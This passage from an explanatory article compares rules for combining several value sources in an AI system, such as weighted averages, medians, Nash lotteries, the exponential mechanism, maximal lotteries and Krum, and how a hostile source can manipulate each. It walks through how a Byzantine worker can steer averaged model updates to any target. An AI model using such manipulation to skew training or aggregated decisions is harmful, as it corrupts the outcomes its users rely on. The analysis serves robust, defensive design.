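The argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's own proof relied on this assumption without stating it. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may no longer be unique. In the charity example, the five sources that favor A have identical scores, so only their combined weight matters.

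The theorem can also use a weaker Pareto condition that applies only when every source is indifferent (Mongin 1994). The group's utility is then still a weighted sum, plus a constant, but some weights could be negative. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto condition lead to rules close to a weighted sum.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. It argues that unless such an AI puts people's utilities on a common scale and adds them, it may choose something that is worse for everyone than another option. For example, if one friend wants to see an opera and the other a football match, but both would prefer a film to a coin flip between the two, then flipping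 the coin is worse for both.

Harsanyi had published a separate argument two years earlier. In it, a rational observer has an equal chance of becoming any of the people affected, and would take on that person's tastes. Chance determines only who the observer becomes, not which policy is chosen. The observer would choose the option with the highest average score. Among the charity's nine honest sources, that is C, which averages 0.85, compared with 0.654 for a random draw.

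### Two challenges to the premises

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to a group. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. If the group is indifferent about who gets it, independence implies that it must also be indifferent between flipping a coin and giving it to one of them outright. Many people think the coin flip is fairer, and random dictatorship offers the same kind of fairness.

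A supporter of averaging can accept a coin flip here, because the two options have the same total and averaging allows any tie-breaking method. Someone who thinks the flip is strictly better must reject an axiom or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. But fairness supports a coin flip mainly when the options have similar totals. Fairness is a weak reason to choose randomly between A and B when all nine honest sources would be better off with C.

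Disagreement about facts causes a different problem, because it can make the Pareto condition and the weighted sum conflict. Suppose one source favors A and is 90 percent sure that a flood is coming, while another favors B and is 90 percent sure that it isn't. A proposal to adopt A if there is a flood and B otherwise gives each an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Both prefer this to C, so the Pareto condition ranks the proposal above C. But A and B each have a total of 1.3 for these two sources, while C has 1.7, so the weighted sum ranks C above the proposal whatever the true chance of a flood.

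Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend from risk, where the probabilities are given, to uncertainty, where people may disagree about them. An AI designer can avoid this problem by taking only scores from the sources and letting the system estimate the probabilities. The system will then sometimes reject a plan that all the sources support for incompatible reasons.

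### Choosing weights and a scale

Harsanyi's theorem provides neither the weights nor a common scale for the sources' scores. These are the same problem, since doubling a source's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that when a rule can use payments, economists usually measure every valuation in dollars. Without payments, the designer has to find another unit.

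The choice doesn't always affect the result. Among the charity's nine honest sources, C wins unless each source favoring A counts more than about 2.9 times as much as each source favoring B, or each source favoring B counts more than about 4.6 times as much as each source favoring A.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive equal weights and a 0-to-1 scale from further axioms. They keep Harsanyi's premises and add anonymity, so swapping two people's preferences cannot change the result. They also consider two conditions from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Under one, preferences about unavailable options are irrelevant, and under the other, removing an option cannot change how the group ranks the rest. No rule satisfies all of these conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one or the other of Arrow's.

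One defense of considering unavailable outcomes uses an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five children prefer option x to option y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. That makes x look better, but under x the fifth child dies of an illness that y would cure. To see how little the extra toy matters, the group must compare going without it to something much worse, such as one of the four dying, even though neither option leads to that outcome.

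If the rule may take unavailable options into account, the axioms lead to a scale that runs from each person's worst conceivable option to their best. If it may not, the scale runs from each person's worst available option to their best. On the second scale, removing H from the charity's list would lower the score that a source favoring A gives to C from 0.85 to about 0.79, because B would become that source's worst available option and so score 0.

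A scale that depends on the available options can lead to cycles, according to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Suppose three sources rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. When only two options are available, normalization turns the choice into a majority vote, so A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A fixed scale over all possible options avoids this, but it is harder to use because the designer must know how the available options compare with every other possible option.

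The 0-to-1 scale, known as range normalization, also has rivals. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2024), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, note that research on distortion commonly makes each source's scores sum to 1 instead. Another method gives every source's scores the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. The choice affects how much influence the hostile source has when all ten sources report honestly:

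| Method | What is equal for every source | Hostile source's influence (honest source = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Gap between best and worst scores | 1 |
| Sum | Total of all scores, with the worst at 0 | 2.15 |
| Variance | Spread around the average score | 0.94 |

An honest source's four scores add up to 2.15, so sum normalization divides each by 2.15. The hostile source likes only H, so it still gives H a full point. Four hostile sources would be enough for H to win under sum normalization, compared with eight under range normalization and nine under variance normalization.

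Leicht (2023) considers this sensitivity an advantage when the sources are moral theories. Each theory has the same total number of points to divide among the options, like a voter dividing points among candidates. A theory can therefore put more of its points on the option that matters most to it. This is useful information when the source is honest, but it also gives extra influence to a hostile source with a single aim.

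*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favors variance normalization because it best gives every source an "equal say". The article shows the problem with range normalization using the example of Sophie, who is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 percent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. The utilitarian theory's scale extends to ten billion lives of agony. The other theory divides almost all actions into permitted and forbidden, so a single lie is at the bottom of its scale. Range normalization treats the lie as being as bad as the ten billion lives of agony, so Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001 percent. Variance normalization reduces that theory's influence because its scores cluster at the two extremes.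 But the variance depends on which options the designer includes and how likely each is to arise, so the designer must still use some judgment.

*best utility normalisation method to date* proposes rescaling each source so that the gap between its favorite option and what it can expect from a random draw equals 1. In the charity example, the original gaps are 0.38 for a source that favors A, 0.45 for one that favors B and 0.9 for the hostile source. The hostile source therefore has less than half the influence of one that favors A, and C still wins. A drawback, which the post acknowledges, is that sources that agree with many others gain from both their numbers and the rescaling. An unusual but honest source would lose influence just as the hostile one does.

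### Are scores comparable at all?

A more basic objection is that one person's 0.5 may not be meaningfully comparable to another's. Harsanyi replied that a rational and impartial decision-maker must act as if such comparisons were possible, even without enough facts to settle them. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, he compared this to uncertainty, where a rational person must act as if every hypothesis had a numerical probability.

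In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng goes further and defends real comparisons, taking as the unit the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, under this method, someone who notices finer differences gains more well-being from the same improvement in circumstances.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different difficulty, that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being. Suppose one outcome gives two people 5 units of well-being each, while another gives the same total but all 10 units go to one person. If both people are averse to risk, their utility might be the square root of their well-being. The equal outcome would then have a total utility of about 4.5, against 3.2 for the unequal one, so adding utilities would favor equality instead of maximizing well-being.

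Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that the theorem alone does not establish utilitarianism, which also requires utility to rise in proportion to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report Sen's broader view that Harsanyi's theorems were hardly relevant to social ethics. The objection is weaker when the weighted-average rule is used to combine stated objectives. A designer can follow the rule without claiming that its totals measure well-being, but then cannot cite a high total as proof that people are better off.

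In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that some objectives, such as total and average well-being, cannot be traded off at a fixed rate. A rate that seems reasonable for today's population could make average well-being almost irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population. Eckersley would let an AI system treat some outcomes as incomparable, but the system would then need another way to decide how to act. Eckersley's suggestions include asking a human and choosing at random, though he considers none ideal.

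The random draw has an advantage here because it needs only each source's favorite. But the case for C over the draw doesn't depend on comparing sources, because each source that favors A or B prefers C on its own scale. C gives both groups a certain 0.85, while the draw gives an expected 0.689 to sources that favor A and 0.611 to those that favor B. A common scale is needed only when some sources would gain and others would lose.

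### The answer to manipulation

By Gibbard's second corollary, when there are at least three options, any ranking-based rule that always finds such compromises (ex ante efficiency) and never rewards lying (strategyproofness) is a dictatorship, with one source permanently in charge.

An ex ante efficient rule is also ex post efficient. If it gave any probability to an option that every source ranked below another, moving that probability to the better option would raise every source's expected utility. By Gibbard's earlier result, the rule must therefore be a random dictatorship. But a random dictatorship that gives two sources equal chances is not ex ante efficient if each scores a compromise at 0.9 and the other's favorite at 0.

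Unequal chances don't solve the problem. If Source 1 has a 95 percent chance of being drawn, it prefers the draw to a compromise it scores at 0.9. But the rule uses only rankings, so it would run the same draw if Source 1 scored the compromise at 0.96. Both sources would then prefer the compromise. Such a case exists for every split of the chances except 100 percent and 0.

Averaging is therefore not unique in letting sources gain by lying. Its supporters can still try to limit how often lies succeed and how much damage they do. A 0-to-1 scale helps because a single hostile report can add at most 1 to A's total relative to C's, while C leads by 1.45 among the nine honest sources. With 900 honest sources in the same proportions, C's lead would be 145.

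Under averaging, as under the random draw, the designer can also screen sources and give no weight to those that fail. If screening misses the hostile source, averaging gives it a tenth of the weight in every decision instead of full control of about one decision in ten.

A source also needs information about the other reports to misreport effectively. A source that favors A gains by underrating C if A and C are nearly tied, but the same lie could help B win if B and C are nearly tied instead. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists strategic misreporting in certain circumstances where a source does not know the others' utilities.

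In large groups, a single report also rarely matters. Suppose two options are evenly matched, the sources' reports are independent, and the difference between a source's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 sources, the totals are within one point of each other about 16 percent of the time. With 10,000 sources, this falls to about 1.6 percent, and it is lower if one option is clearly better on average. Even a little effort in planning a lie, or a small risk of exclusion, can then outweigh the expected gain. This reasoning does not apply to sources that coordinate, because their reports are not independent, or to a source that stands to gain so much that even a small chance of success justifies the effort and risk.

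## The case for medians, per-question votes and compromises with a random fallback

In the charity example, the random draw gives H a one in ten chance and never picks C. The weighted-average rule picks C but gives sources a reason to lie. A designer could instead use a median, a separate vote on each question, a compromise with a random draw as the fallback, or a lottery that favors options with broad support. Hylland's theorem constrains all of these, so each one restricts what sources may want, accepts some lying, or gives up unanimity.

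### Medians

Suppose the charity only has to choose what percentage of its food goes to the neediest pantries. Five sources want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90 percent. The average is 42 and the median, the middle report, is 30. The source that wants 60 can pull the average up to 50 by reporting 100, but the median stays at 30.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof on a line when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each source likes outcomes less the further they are from its ideal in either direction. The source that wants 60 can move the median only by reporting less than 30, which lowers it. A coalition can raise the median only if a member who wants 30 or less reports more than 30, which leaves that member worse off.

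With an even number of sources, the usual fix is to take the midpoint of the two middle reports, but this gives sources a reason to lie again. If two sources want 20 and 80, the midpoint is 50, and the first can lower it to 40 by reporting 0. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes Moulin's remedy, which is to add a fictitious voter with a fixed report. If that voter always reports 50, the median is 50, and neither source can move it closer to the value it wants by lying.

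A hostile minority cannot push the median outside the range of the honest reports, but it can move the median far within that range if the honest sources are polarized. If five honest sources want 20 and four want 80, the median is 20. Adding two hostile sources that report 100 moves it to 80.

Moulin's guarantee also requires the median to be the outcome itself. A designer could instead pick the option with the highest median score, but a source could then gain by lying, because it cares which option wins, not how close each median is to its own score. This rule can also reject a good compromise. Among the nine honest sources, the median scores are 1 for A, 0.85 for C and 0.3 for B, so A beats the compromise C even though C has a much higher total. Researchers have nevertheless built a median into an algorithm for RLHF.

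Many decisions have several dimensions, such as how to divide food among three pantries. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each dimension separately. It is strategyproof for sources that want the outcome as close as possible to their ideal. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 1984 result that, in two dimensions, only generalized versions of this median are strategyproof, continuous and treat sources equally.

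Taking the median of each coordinate separately does not stop coalitions, and it can produce odd results. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider three voters with ideals (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If these are shares of the charity's food, each voter wants all of it to go to a different pantry. The median for every pantry is 0, so nobody gets any food. No voter can gain by lying alone, but if all three falsely report an equal split as their ideal, the food is split equally and the outcome's distance from each true ideal falls from 1 to about 0.82.

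The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the reports, and here it gives the equal split when every source reports honestly. El-Mhamdi and colleagues picture every source pulling the outcome toward its report with the same force, however far away the report is, until the forces cancel out. This prevents any minority from placing the outcome wherever it likes, which even a single source can do under plain averaging.

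A source can still gain by changing the direction in which it pulls the geometric median. Exaggeration alone achieves nothing because moving a report directly away from the median leaves the median where it was, as *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) points out. In one example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues with three voters, one of them very far away, the outcome is up to 15 percent farther from a source's ideal when the source is honest than when it tells the best lie. They also prove that no upper limit on the ratio of these two distances holds in every case.

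The worst cases occur only when the other reports fall almost on one line. For large groups whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution in five or more dimensions, El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from lying that depends on how unevenly the population disagrees across dimensions. If it disagrees equally in every direction, the possible gain shrinks toward zero. If one dimension is much more polarized, a liar does best by reporting a position closer to that dimension. If others do the same, the group may end up ignoring every other dimension. Weakening the pull along polarized dimensions can help, but finding the right adjustment in general is an open problem.

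### A separate vote on each question

When a question has only two answers, coded 0 for no and 1 for yes, the median is the majority's answer. A coordinate-wise median over several such questions is therefore a separate majority vote on each. The charity could split its policy into questions such as whether to deliver on Sundays. A proposal to divert food to a reseller would then lose by nine votes to one. A deployed AI system could likewise hold a vote on each query it receives.

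Separate votes are strategyproof if preferences are *separable*, meaning a source's preferred answer to one question never depends on the answers to the others. A false vote can then only replace an answer the source likes with one it doesn't.

Suppose instead that the charity can afford two of three new services, and each of three sources wants a different pair. Every service has two supporters, so all three pass and the charity goes bankrupt, which every source considers the worst outcome. A single vote on whole packages would avoid this, but sources would again be choosing among many options and have opportunities to lie.

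Even with separable preferences, separate votes can leave everyone worse off, because they ignore how much each question matters to each source. For example, with three sources and three questions, each source might be in the minority on one question worth 5 points to it and in the majority on the other two, worth 1 point each. Majority votes would then give every source 2 points, while the opposite answers would give each 5. Newberry and Ord (2021) raise this problem in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* for decisions that involve several moral theories. They note that bundling all the questions together solves it but makes the decision too complex to be practical.

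### Compromise first, then a draw

*Robust Mechanism Design and Dominant Strategy Voting Rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2011) analyzes a rule that lets two sources compromise without risking what a random draw between their favorites would give them. Each source names its favorite and lists every option it would accept. If the lists overlap, the rule picks an option on both. Otherwise it draws one of the two favorites at random.

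The two friends who disagree about the opera and football can both list the film, which each prefers to an even draw. A friend who wants no compromise can list only a favorite, and then gets either it or the draw.

Börgers and Smith prove that, whenever both sources have some chance of being drawn, this rule has an *equilibrium* that is at least as good as the random draw for both sources and sometimes better. In an equilibrium, no source expects to gain by changing its strategy alone. Hylland's theorem does not rule this out, because the rule isn't strategyproof. A source's best list depends on what it believes about the other source.

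Those beliefs may be wrong. Suppose one friend scores the opera 1, the film 0.6 and football 0, and accepts the film because they believe the other friend wants football. In fact the other scores the film 1 and the opera 0.9. The film wins with a total of 1.6, but the even draw between the opera and the film would have had an expected total of 1.75. Börgers and Smith prove that if a rule's equilibrium sometimes beats the random draw's expected total, judged by the sources' actual scores, it must sometimes fall short of it.

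The rule also has an equilibrium without compromise, since neither friend gains by listing the film if the other doesn't. Börgers and Smith expect their results to extend to more than two sources but have not proved it.

Requiring everyone to accept the compromise is a more serious problem in a larger group. In the charity example, all nine honest sources would accept C, but the hostile source refuses because it scores C at 0 and the draw gives it a 10 percent chance of H. The honest sources are then left with the draw, which they all like less than C. The hostile source can block C without lying, and reducing its chance in the draw would not remove its veto.

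*Towards a New Democracy* describes a similar problem in an assembly that cannot agree on one of two proposals. The majority has a reason to let talks fail if a majority vote follows, and the minority has a reason to let them fail if a random draw follows.

One remedy is to let a compromise pass despite a few refusals. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* analyzes a rule that picks an option for certain if all but k sources put it first, and otherwise uses an equal random draw. With k = 1, if nine honest sources put C first, the rule picks C for certain even if the one hostile source puts something else first.

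This rule also makes an agreement to name C easier to keep than under the plain draw. A member that favors A gets 0.85 by keeping the agreement and 0.78 by breaking it. The rule is strategyproof only for sources whose gap in value between first and second choice is at least k times the gap between second and worst. The honest sources do not meet this condition, but the lie they would gain from is the one that produces the compromise. Two hostile sources would defeat the rule unless the designer raised k to 2, and that higher k would also let the group overrule two honest dissenters.

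Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, propose two rules that let part of a group compromise while every other source keeps its share of the draw. Their *Nash Lottery* takes a score from each source for every option and chooses the lottery that maximizes

log(u₁) + log(u₂) + … + log(uₙ),

where uᵢ is source i's expected utility. The logarithm makes it very costly to leave any source with almost nothing. In the charity example, the result is C with probability 0.9 and H with probability 0.1. The honest sources each get 0.765, the same as if they had all agreed to name C in a random draw, but they don't have to organize anything.

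The Nash Lottery isn't strategyproof. If one source that favors A reports 0 for everything else, the lottery shifts to about 57 percent C, 33 percent A and 10 percent H. The liar's expected utility rises from 0.765 to about 0.81, and the sources favoring B drop to about 0.58.

The other rule, *MaxParC*, lets sources approve an option conditionally. A source that rates C at 20 approves it if fewer than 20 percent of the sources don't. Suppose all nine honest sources give C this rating and the hostile source gives it 0. Only 10 percent refuse, so the nine approvals take effect. The rule then draws one source and picks, from the options that source approves, the one with the most approvals overall. C again wins with probability 0.9 and H with 0.1. If a second source refused, refusals would reach 20 percent and the other eight approvals would not take effect, so no source would give up its favorite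 for a compromise that failed.

Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions with voters who were honest, lazy or strategic to varying degrees. On a scale from 0 for a voter's worst option to 100 for the best, average satisfaction was about 67 under range voting and several other majoritarian rules, 61 under the Nash Lottery and MaxParC, and 57 under the plain random draw. The Nash Lottery and MaxParC therefore closed about 4 points of the 10-point gap between the random draw and the majoritarian rules. Strategic voters had no clear advantage over lazy ones, but the simulations did not test sources that wanted to harm the others.

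### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version of this idea, delegates negotiate and may trade votes on different decisions or propose new options. Each delegate then votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord prefer not to call this a random dictatorship, because a delegate may vote for a negotiated compromise instead of its favorite.

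In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent confidence that only human welfare matters, which favors pork pie, and 30 percent that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, which favors linguine with clams. She has 10 percent confidence that the welfare of all animals matters, which favors lentil curry, and 20 percent in a view that forbids pork but allows the other two dishes. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly. But curry is the worst dinner for the human-welfare delegates, so they would agree to it only in return for votes on some other decision.

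In the charity example, the nine honest delegates can agree on C without the hostile one, but the hostile delegate keeps its 10 percent chance of H. Newberry and Ord would remove that chance by having the delegates negotiate as if chance will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes, which makes C certain.

The trick works for imaginary delegates because Kira can stipulate that they don't know how the final decision is made. Real people would find out, and the five sources that favor A would then have no reason to settle for C, since they already outnumber every other group.

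Bargaining also gives sources a new way to lie. Newberry and Ord see every group's incentive to bargain, even with small minorities, as an advantage. But a source could pretend to want something terrible and demand concessions for not voting for it.

They also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that no weighted average would select. Suppose one theory scores option A at 1 and option B at 0.1, the other theory reverses those scores, and both score a compromise at 0.5. Whatever the weights, A or B has a higher weighted average than the compromise. But a fair coin flip between A and B gives each theory an expected score of 0.55, so delegates who care only about expected scores would also reject the compromise.

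Some decisions need no random draw, because the group can divide the resource it is allocating. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. The food charity could divide its food in the same way, but the hostile source would then certainly divert a tenth of it, instead of having a one in ten chance of diverting all of it.

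### Chances that rise with the total score

McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, reduce the incentive to lie by limiting how much any one report can change the outcome. Differential privacy is a standard for protecting personal data. It requires that a change in one person's data alter the probability of any published result by no more than a small factor. Their *exponential mechanism* meets this standard by choosing at random, with much better chances for options with higher totals. In its simplest form, if T(x) is the total score of option x, then

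P(x) = exp(T(x)) / [exp(T(A)) + exp(T(B)) + exp(T(C)) + exp(T(H))].

When the hostile source reports its true scores, the totals are 6.2 for A, 5.5 for B, 7.65 for C and 1 for H. Their exponentials are about 493, 245, 2,101 and 2.7, so C wins about 74 percent of the time, A 17 percent, B 9 percent and H 0.1 percent.

The formula limits one source's influence because a source that changes its report can change each total by at most 1. The numerator can therefore grow by a factor of at most e, about 2.72, and the denominator can shrink by at most the same factor, since each of its terms can. An option's probability can therefore grow by a factor of at most e², about 7.4. The hostile source nearly reaches this limit. H's chance is 0.013 percent if the source gives H a 0 and every other option a 1, and 0.096 percent if it does the reverse.

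The designer can adjust the limit by multiplying every total by a constant k before taking exponentials. One source can then change a probability by a factor of at most e²ᵏ, and a coalition of g sources by at most that factor raised to the power g. In the charity example, the choice of k has these effects:

| k | A | B | C | H | Largest factor for one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 26% | 25% | 28% | 20% | 1.1 |
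| 1 | 17% | 9% | 74% | 0.1% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 98.6% | almost 0 | 403 |

With ten sources, a k small enough to make lying nearly pointless also makes the choice nearly independent of what the sources report, and H does better than under the random draw. Large groups can avoid this tradeoff. With 1,000 sources in the same proportions and k = 0.05, C wins more than 99.9 percent of the time.

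This is because the likely loss of total score does not grow with the number of sources. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard bound under which, with four options and k = 1, the winner's total is within about 4.4 points of the highest total at least 95 percent of the time. The paper also adapts the mechanism to ordinary voting rules by making other options less likely to be chosen the more ballots it would take to change the winner. With four options and the same privacy limit, the mechanism has a 95 percent chance of giving the right result if changing the winner would take at least six ballots.

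A source with limited influence can still gain by misreporting its scores. With k = 1, a source that favors A gets an expected value of about 0.828 from an honest report. If it raises its score for C from 0.85 to 1 and lowers its score for B from 0.3 to 0, the expected value rises to about 0.841. The source gains by overstating its scores for options it prefers to the expected outcome and understating its scores for the rest.

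Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, generalize the objection. If no report has much effect, all strategies are almost equally good, so honesty has no special advantage. In some cases lying is better than honesty whatever the others do, and the result can be bad for the designer.

They fix this by using, with a small probability, a different rule that ignores total welfare and penalizes lying. In their example, a government picks two of three retraining programs and each person joins one. The exponential mechanism usually picks the pair. Occasionally, the government instead picks a pair at random and assigns each person to whichever of the two they ranked higher, so anyone who lied may end up in the program they like less. In a large enough group, this small risk outweighs the even smaller gain from lying. The average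 loss shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of ln(n)/n, where n is the number of people.

The charity cannot penalize liars individually in this way because the same policy applies to all its sources. It could occasionally use one source's scores to choose between two random lotteries. A source that lied about the strength of its preferences could then get the lottery it liked less, but the scores used would sometimes come from a hostile source.

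The exponential mechanism also gives every option some chance of being chosen, even one that all the sources rank last. A 0.1 percent risk of H may be acceptable once, but over 1,000 separate decisions, the chance of getting H at least once would be about 62 percent.

### Lotteries built from majority votes

*Maximal lotteries* use chance only when majority votes produce no clear winner. For each pair of options, the *margin* is the number of sources that prefer the first minus the number that prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery is at least zero. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains this as a game in which an adversary sees the lottery and tries to find another that beats it. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and, independently, Peter Fishburn in 1984.

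An option that beats every other in head-to-head votes is the *Condorcet winner*, and a maximal lottery always picks it. The lottery randomizes when majorities form a cycle. Suppose four sources rank the options A-B-C, three rank them B-C-A, and two rank them C-A-B. Then A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 5/9, B 1/9 and C 3/9. Its expected margin against A is (1/9) × (−3) + (3/9) × 1 = 0, because B loses to A by 3 and C beats A by 1. The expected margins against B and C are also zero.

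In the charity example, H loses every head-to-head vote by nine to one, so a maximal lottery never picks it. If the hostile source ranks the rest A, C, B, then A beats both B and C by six to four, and the lottery always picks A. This removes the hostile source's chance of getting H, but the honest sources also lose their compromise, because vote margins don't measure how strongly each source prefers one option to another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) nevertheless describes a measure of welfare loss by which maximal lotteries are optimal.

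Sources can manipulate maximal lotteries by lying about their lower choices. Suppose three sources rank the options A-C-B, B-C-A and C-A-B. C is the Condorcet winner, so it is certain to win. If the first source falsely reports A-B-C, the majorities form a cycle and each option has a one in three chance. If that source scores A at 1, C at 0.4 and B at 0, the lie raises its expected utility from 0.4 to about 0.47.

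*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) studies sources that prefer one lottery to another if, when both are drawn, it is more likely to give them the better outcome. Maximal lotteries are efficient by this standard and never leave such a source worse off for taking part, but they are not strategyproof.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes maximal lotteries for training language models. Standard RLHF gives each answer a single reward, so it cannot represent cyclic majority preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), Khalaf, Wang and colleagues found that the lotteries can favor models that serve some groups of users very badly. Their alternative optimizes the worst result over plausible changes in the mix of preferences.

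Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) prove in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that when at least three sources rank m options, no fully strategyproof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance of being chosen. This limit is 50 percent with four options and 20 percent with ten.

The pair vote, a majority vote between two randomly drawn options, reaches this limit. It is also the only strategyproof rule that treats all sources alike and all options alike while never choosing an option that loses every head-to-head vote. This makes it attractive against a hostile source whose favorite everyone else ranks last.

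The pair vote is less efficient than the random draw. With four options, it can give a probability of 1/3 to an option that every source ranks below the same alternative, which the random draw never does. Brandt and colleagues show that a designer has to trade protection against such inferior options for a stronger guarantee to Condorcet winners. With m options, where m is at least four, and at least five sources, a strategyproof rule that guarantees a Condorcet winner a probability of α must sometimes give an inferior option a probability of at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1).

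Mixtures of the equal random draw and the pair vote achieve the best possible trade-off. If the charity flips a coin to decide which of the two to use, A has a 50 percent chance of winning, B 28 percent, C 17 percent and H 5 percent. By contrast, Brandt and colleagues' results imply that a strategyproof rule for four options that gives an inferior option at most a 1 percent chance must use random dictatorship at least 96 percent of the time.

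## How far a dishonest source can move each rule

If sources may report any number, a single source can make the weighted-average rule choose any option. If scores are limited to the range from 0 to 1, a few liars can only tip the choice between options that the honest sources value almost equally, although a large enough group can still force any outcome. The limit makes no difference under the random draw, because a source controls the outcome only when it is drawn, and its chance of being drawn is fixed.

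### One report without a limit

Among the charity's nine honest sources, C has 7.65 points and H has none. If the hostile source reports 8 for H and 0 for everything else, H wins. Reducing the hostile source's weight only raises the score it has to report. With a hundredth of an honest source's weight, it would need to give H more than 765 instead of more than 7.65. A weight of zero would stop it, but the designer would have to know which source to exclude.

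A dishonest source needs to know very little about the other reports, since any large enough number works. If two hostile sources want different options, the one that reports the larger number wins, and the honest scores no longer matter.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved a general version of this result for models that many computers train together. Each computer, or worker, proposes a change to the model's parameters as a list of numbers (a vector), and a central server combines the proposals, usually by averaging them. A *Byzantine* worker can propose any vector, and the proof assumes that it has access to the other workers' proposals.

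Suppose the server computes λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is worker i's proposal and no weight λᵢ is zero. Worker n can then force any result U by proposing

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

A Byzantine worker, which can submit any value, can cancel the other proposals and move the average to its target, U. If two workers propose 2 and 4 and a third wants the average to be 100, it proposes 294. No linear combination can therefore tolerate even one arbitrary input. A hostile value source has an easier task than a Byzantine worker because it only has to make one option rank highest, not produce an exact result.

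Blanchard and colleagues looked for a rule that isn't linear. One candidate picks the proposal with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. One of the two can make an extreme proposal that drags the average far away, and the other can then win by proposing that distant average. Their own rule, *Krum*, counts only the distances from each proposal to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors, where f is the number of Byzantine workers the designer wants to withstand. It works if 2f + 2 is less than n and the honest proposals don't scatter too widely. With ten workers, Krum can therefore withstand three Byzantine ones.

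A designer could apply Krum to the charity's ten reports by treating each one as a vector of four scores. With f = 1, Krum sums the squared distances from each report to its seven nearest neighbors. The total is 2.94 for a report that favors A, 3.92 for one that favors B, and about 19.7 for the hostile source's true values. Krum selects a report that favors A, so the charity adopts A. This excludes the hostile source but also loses the compromise C.

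Krum suits cases where all workers are estimating the same quantity, because an unusual proposal is then probably wrong. But honest value sources can disagree without any being mistaken, so Krum would treat an honest minority much like an attacker.

### Moral theories with enormous stakes

A source can also dominate a weighted sum without lying. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot in a burning building. The robot sees one collapsed person through an open door, and there is a 50 percent chance that four residents are behind a closed door. It has time for only one room.

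A utilitarian theory favors the left room, where the robot would save two people on average. A deontological theory, which judges actions by duties, imposes a near-absolute duty to save the person in plain view. The robot has 99 percent confidence in the first theory and 1 percent in the second.

| | Utilitarian theory | Deontological theory | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
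| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the utilitarian theory, in which it has 99 percent confidence. The two options' scores differ by 1 under the utilitarian theory and by 9,000 under the deontological theory, so the robot follows the deontological theory whenever its confidence in that theory exceeds 1/9,001, or about 0.01 percent.

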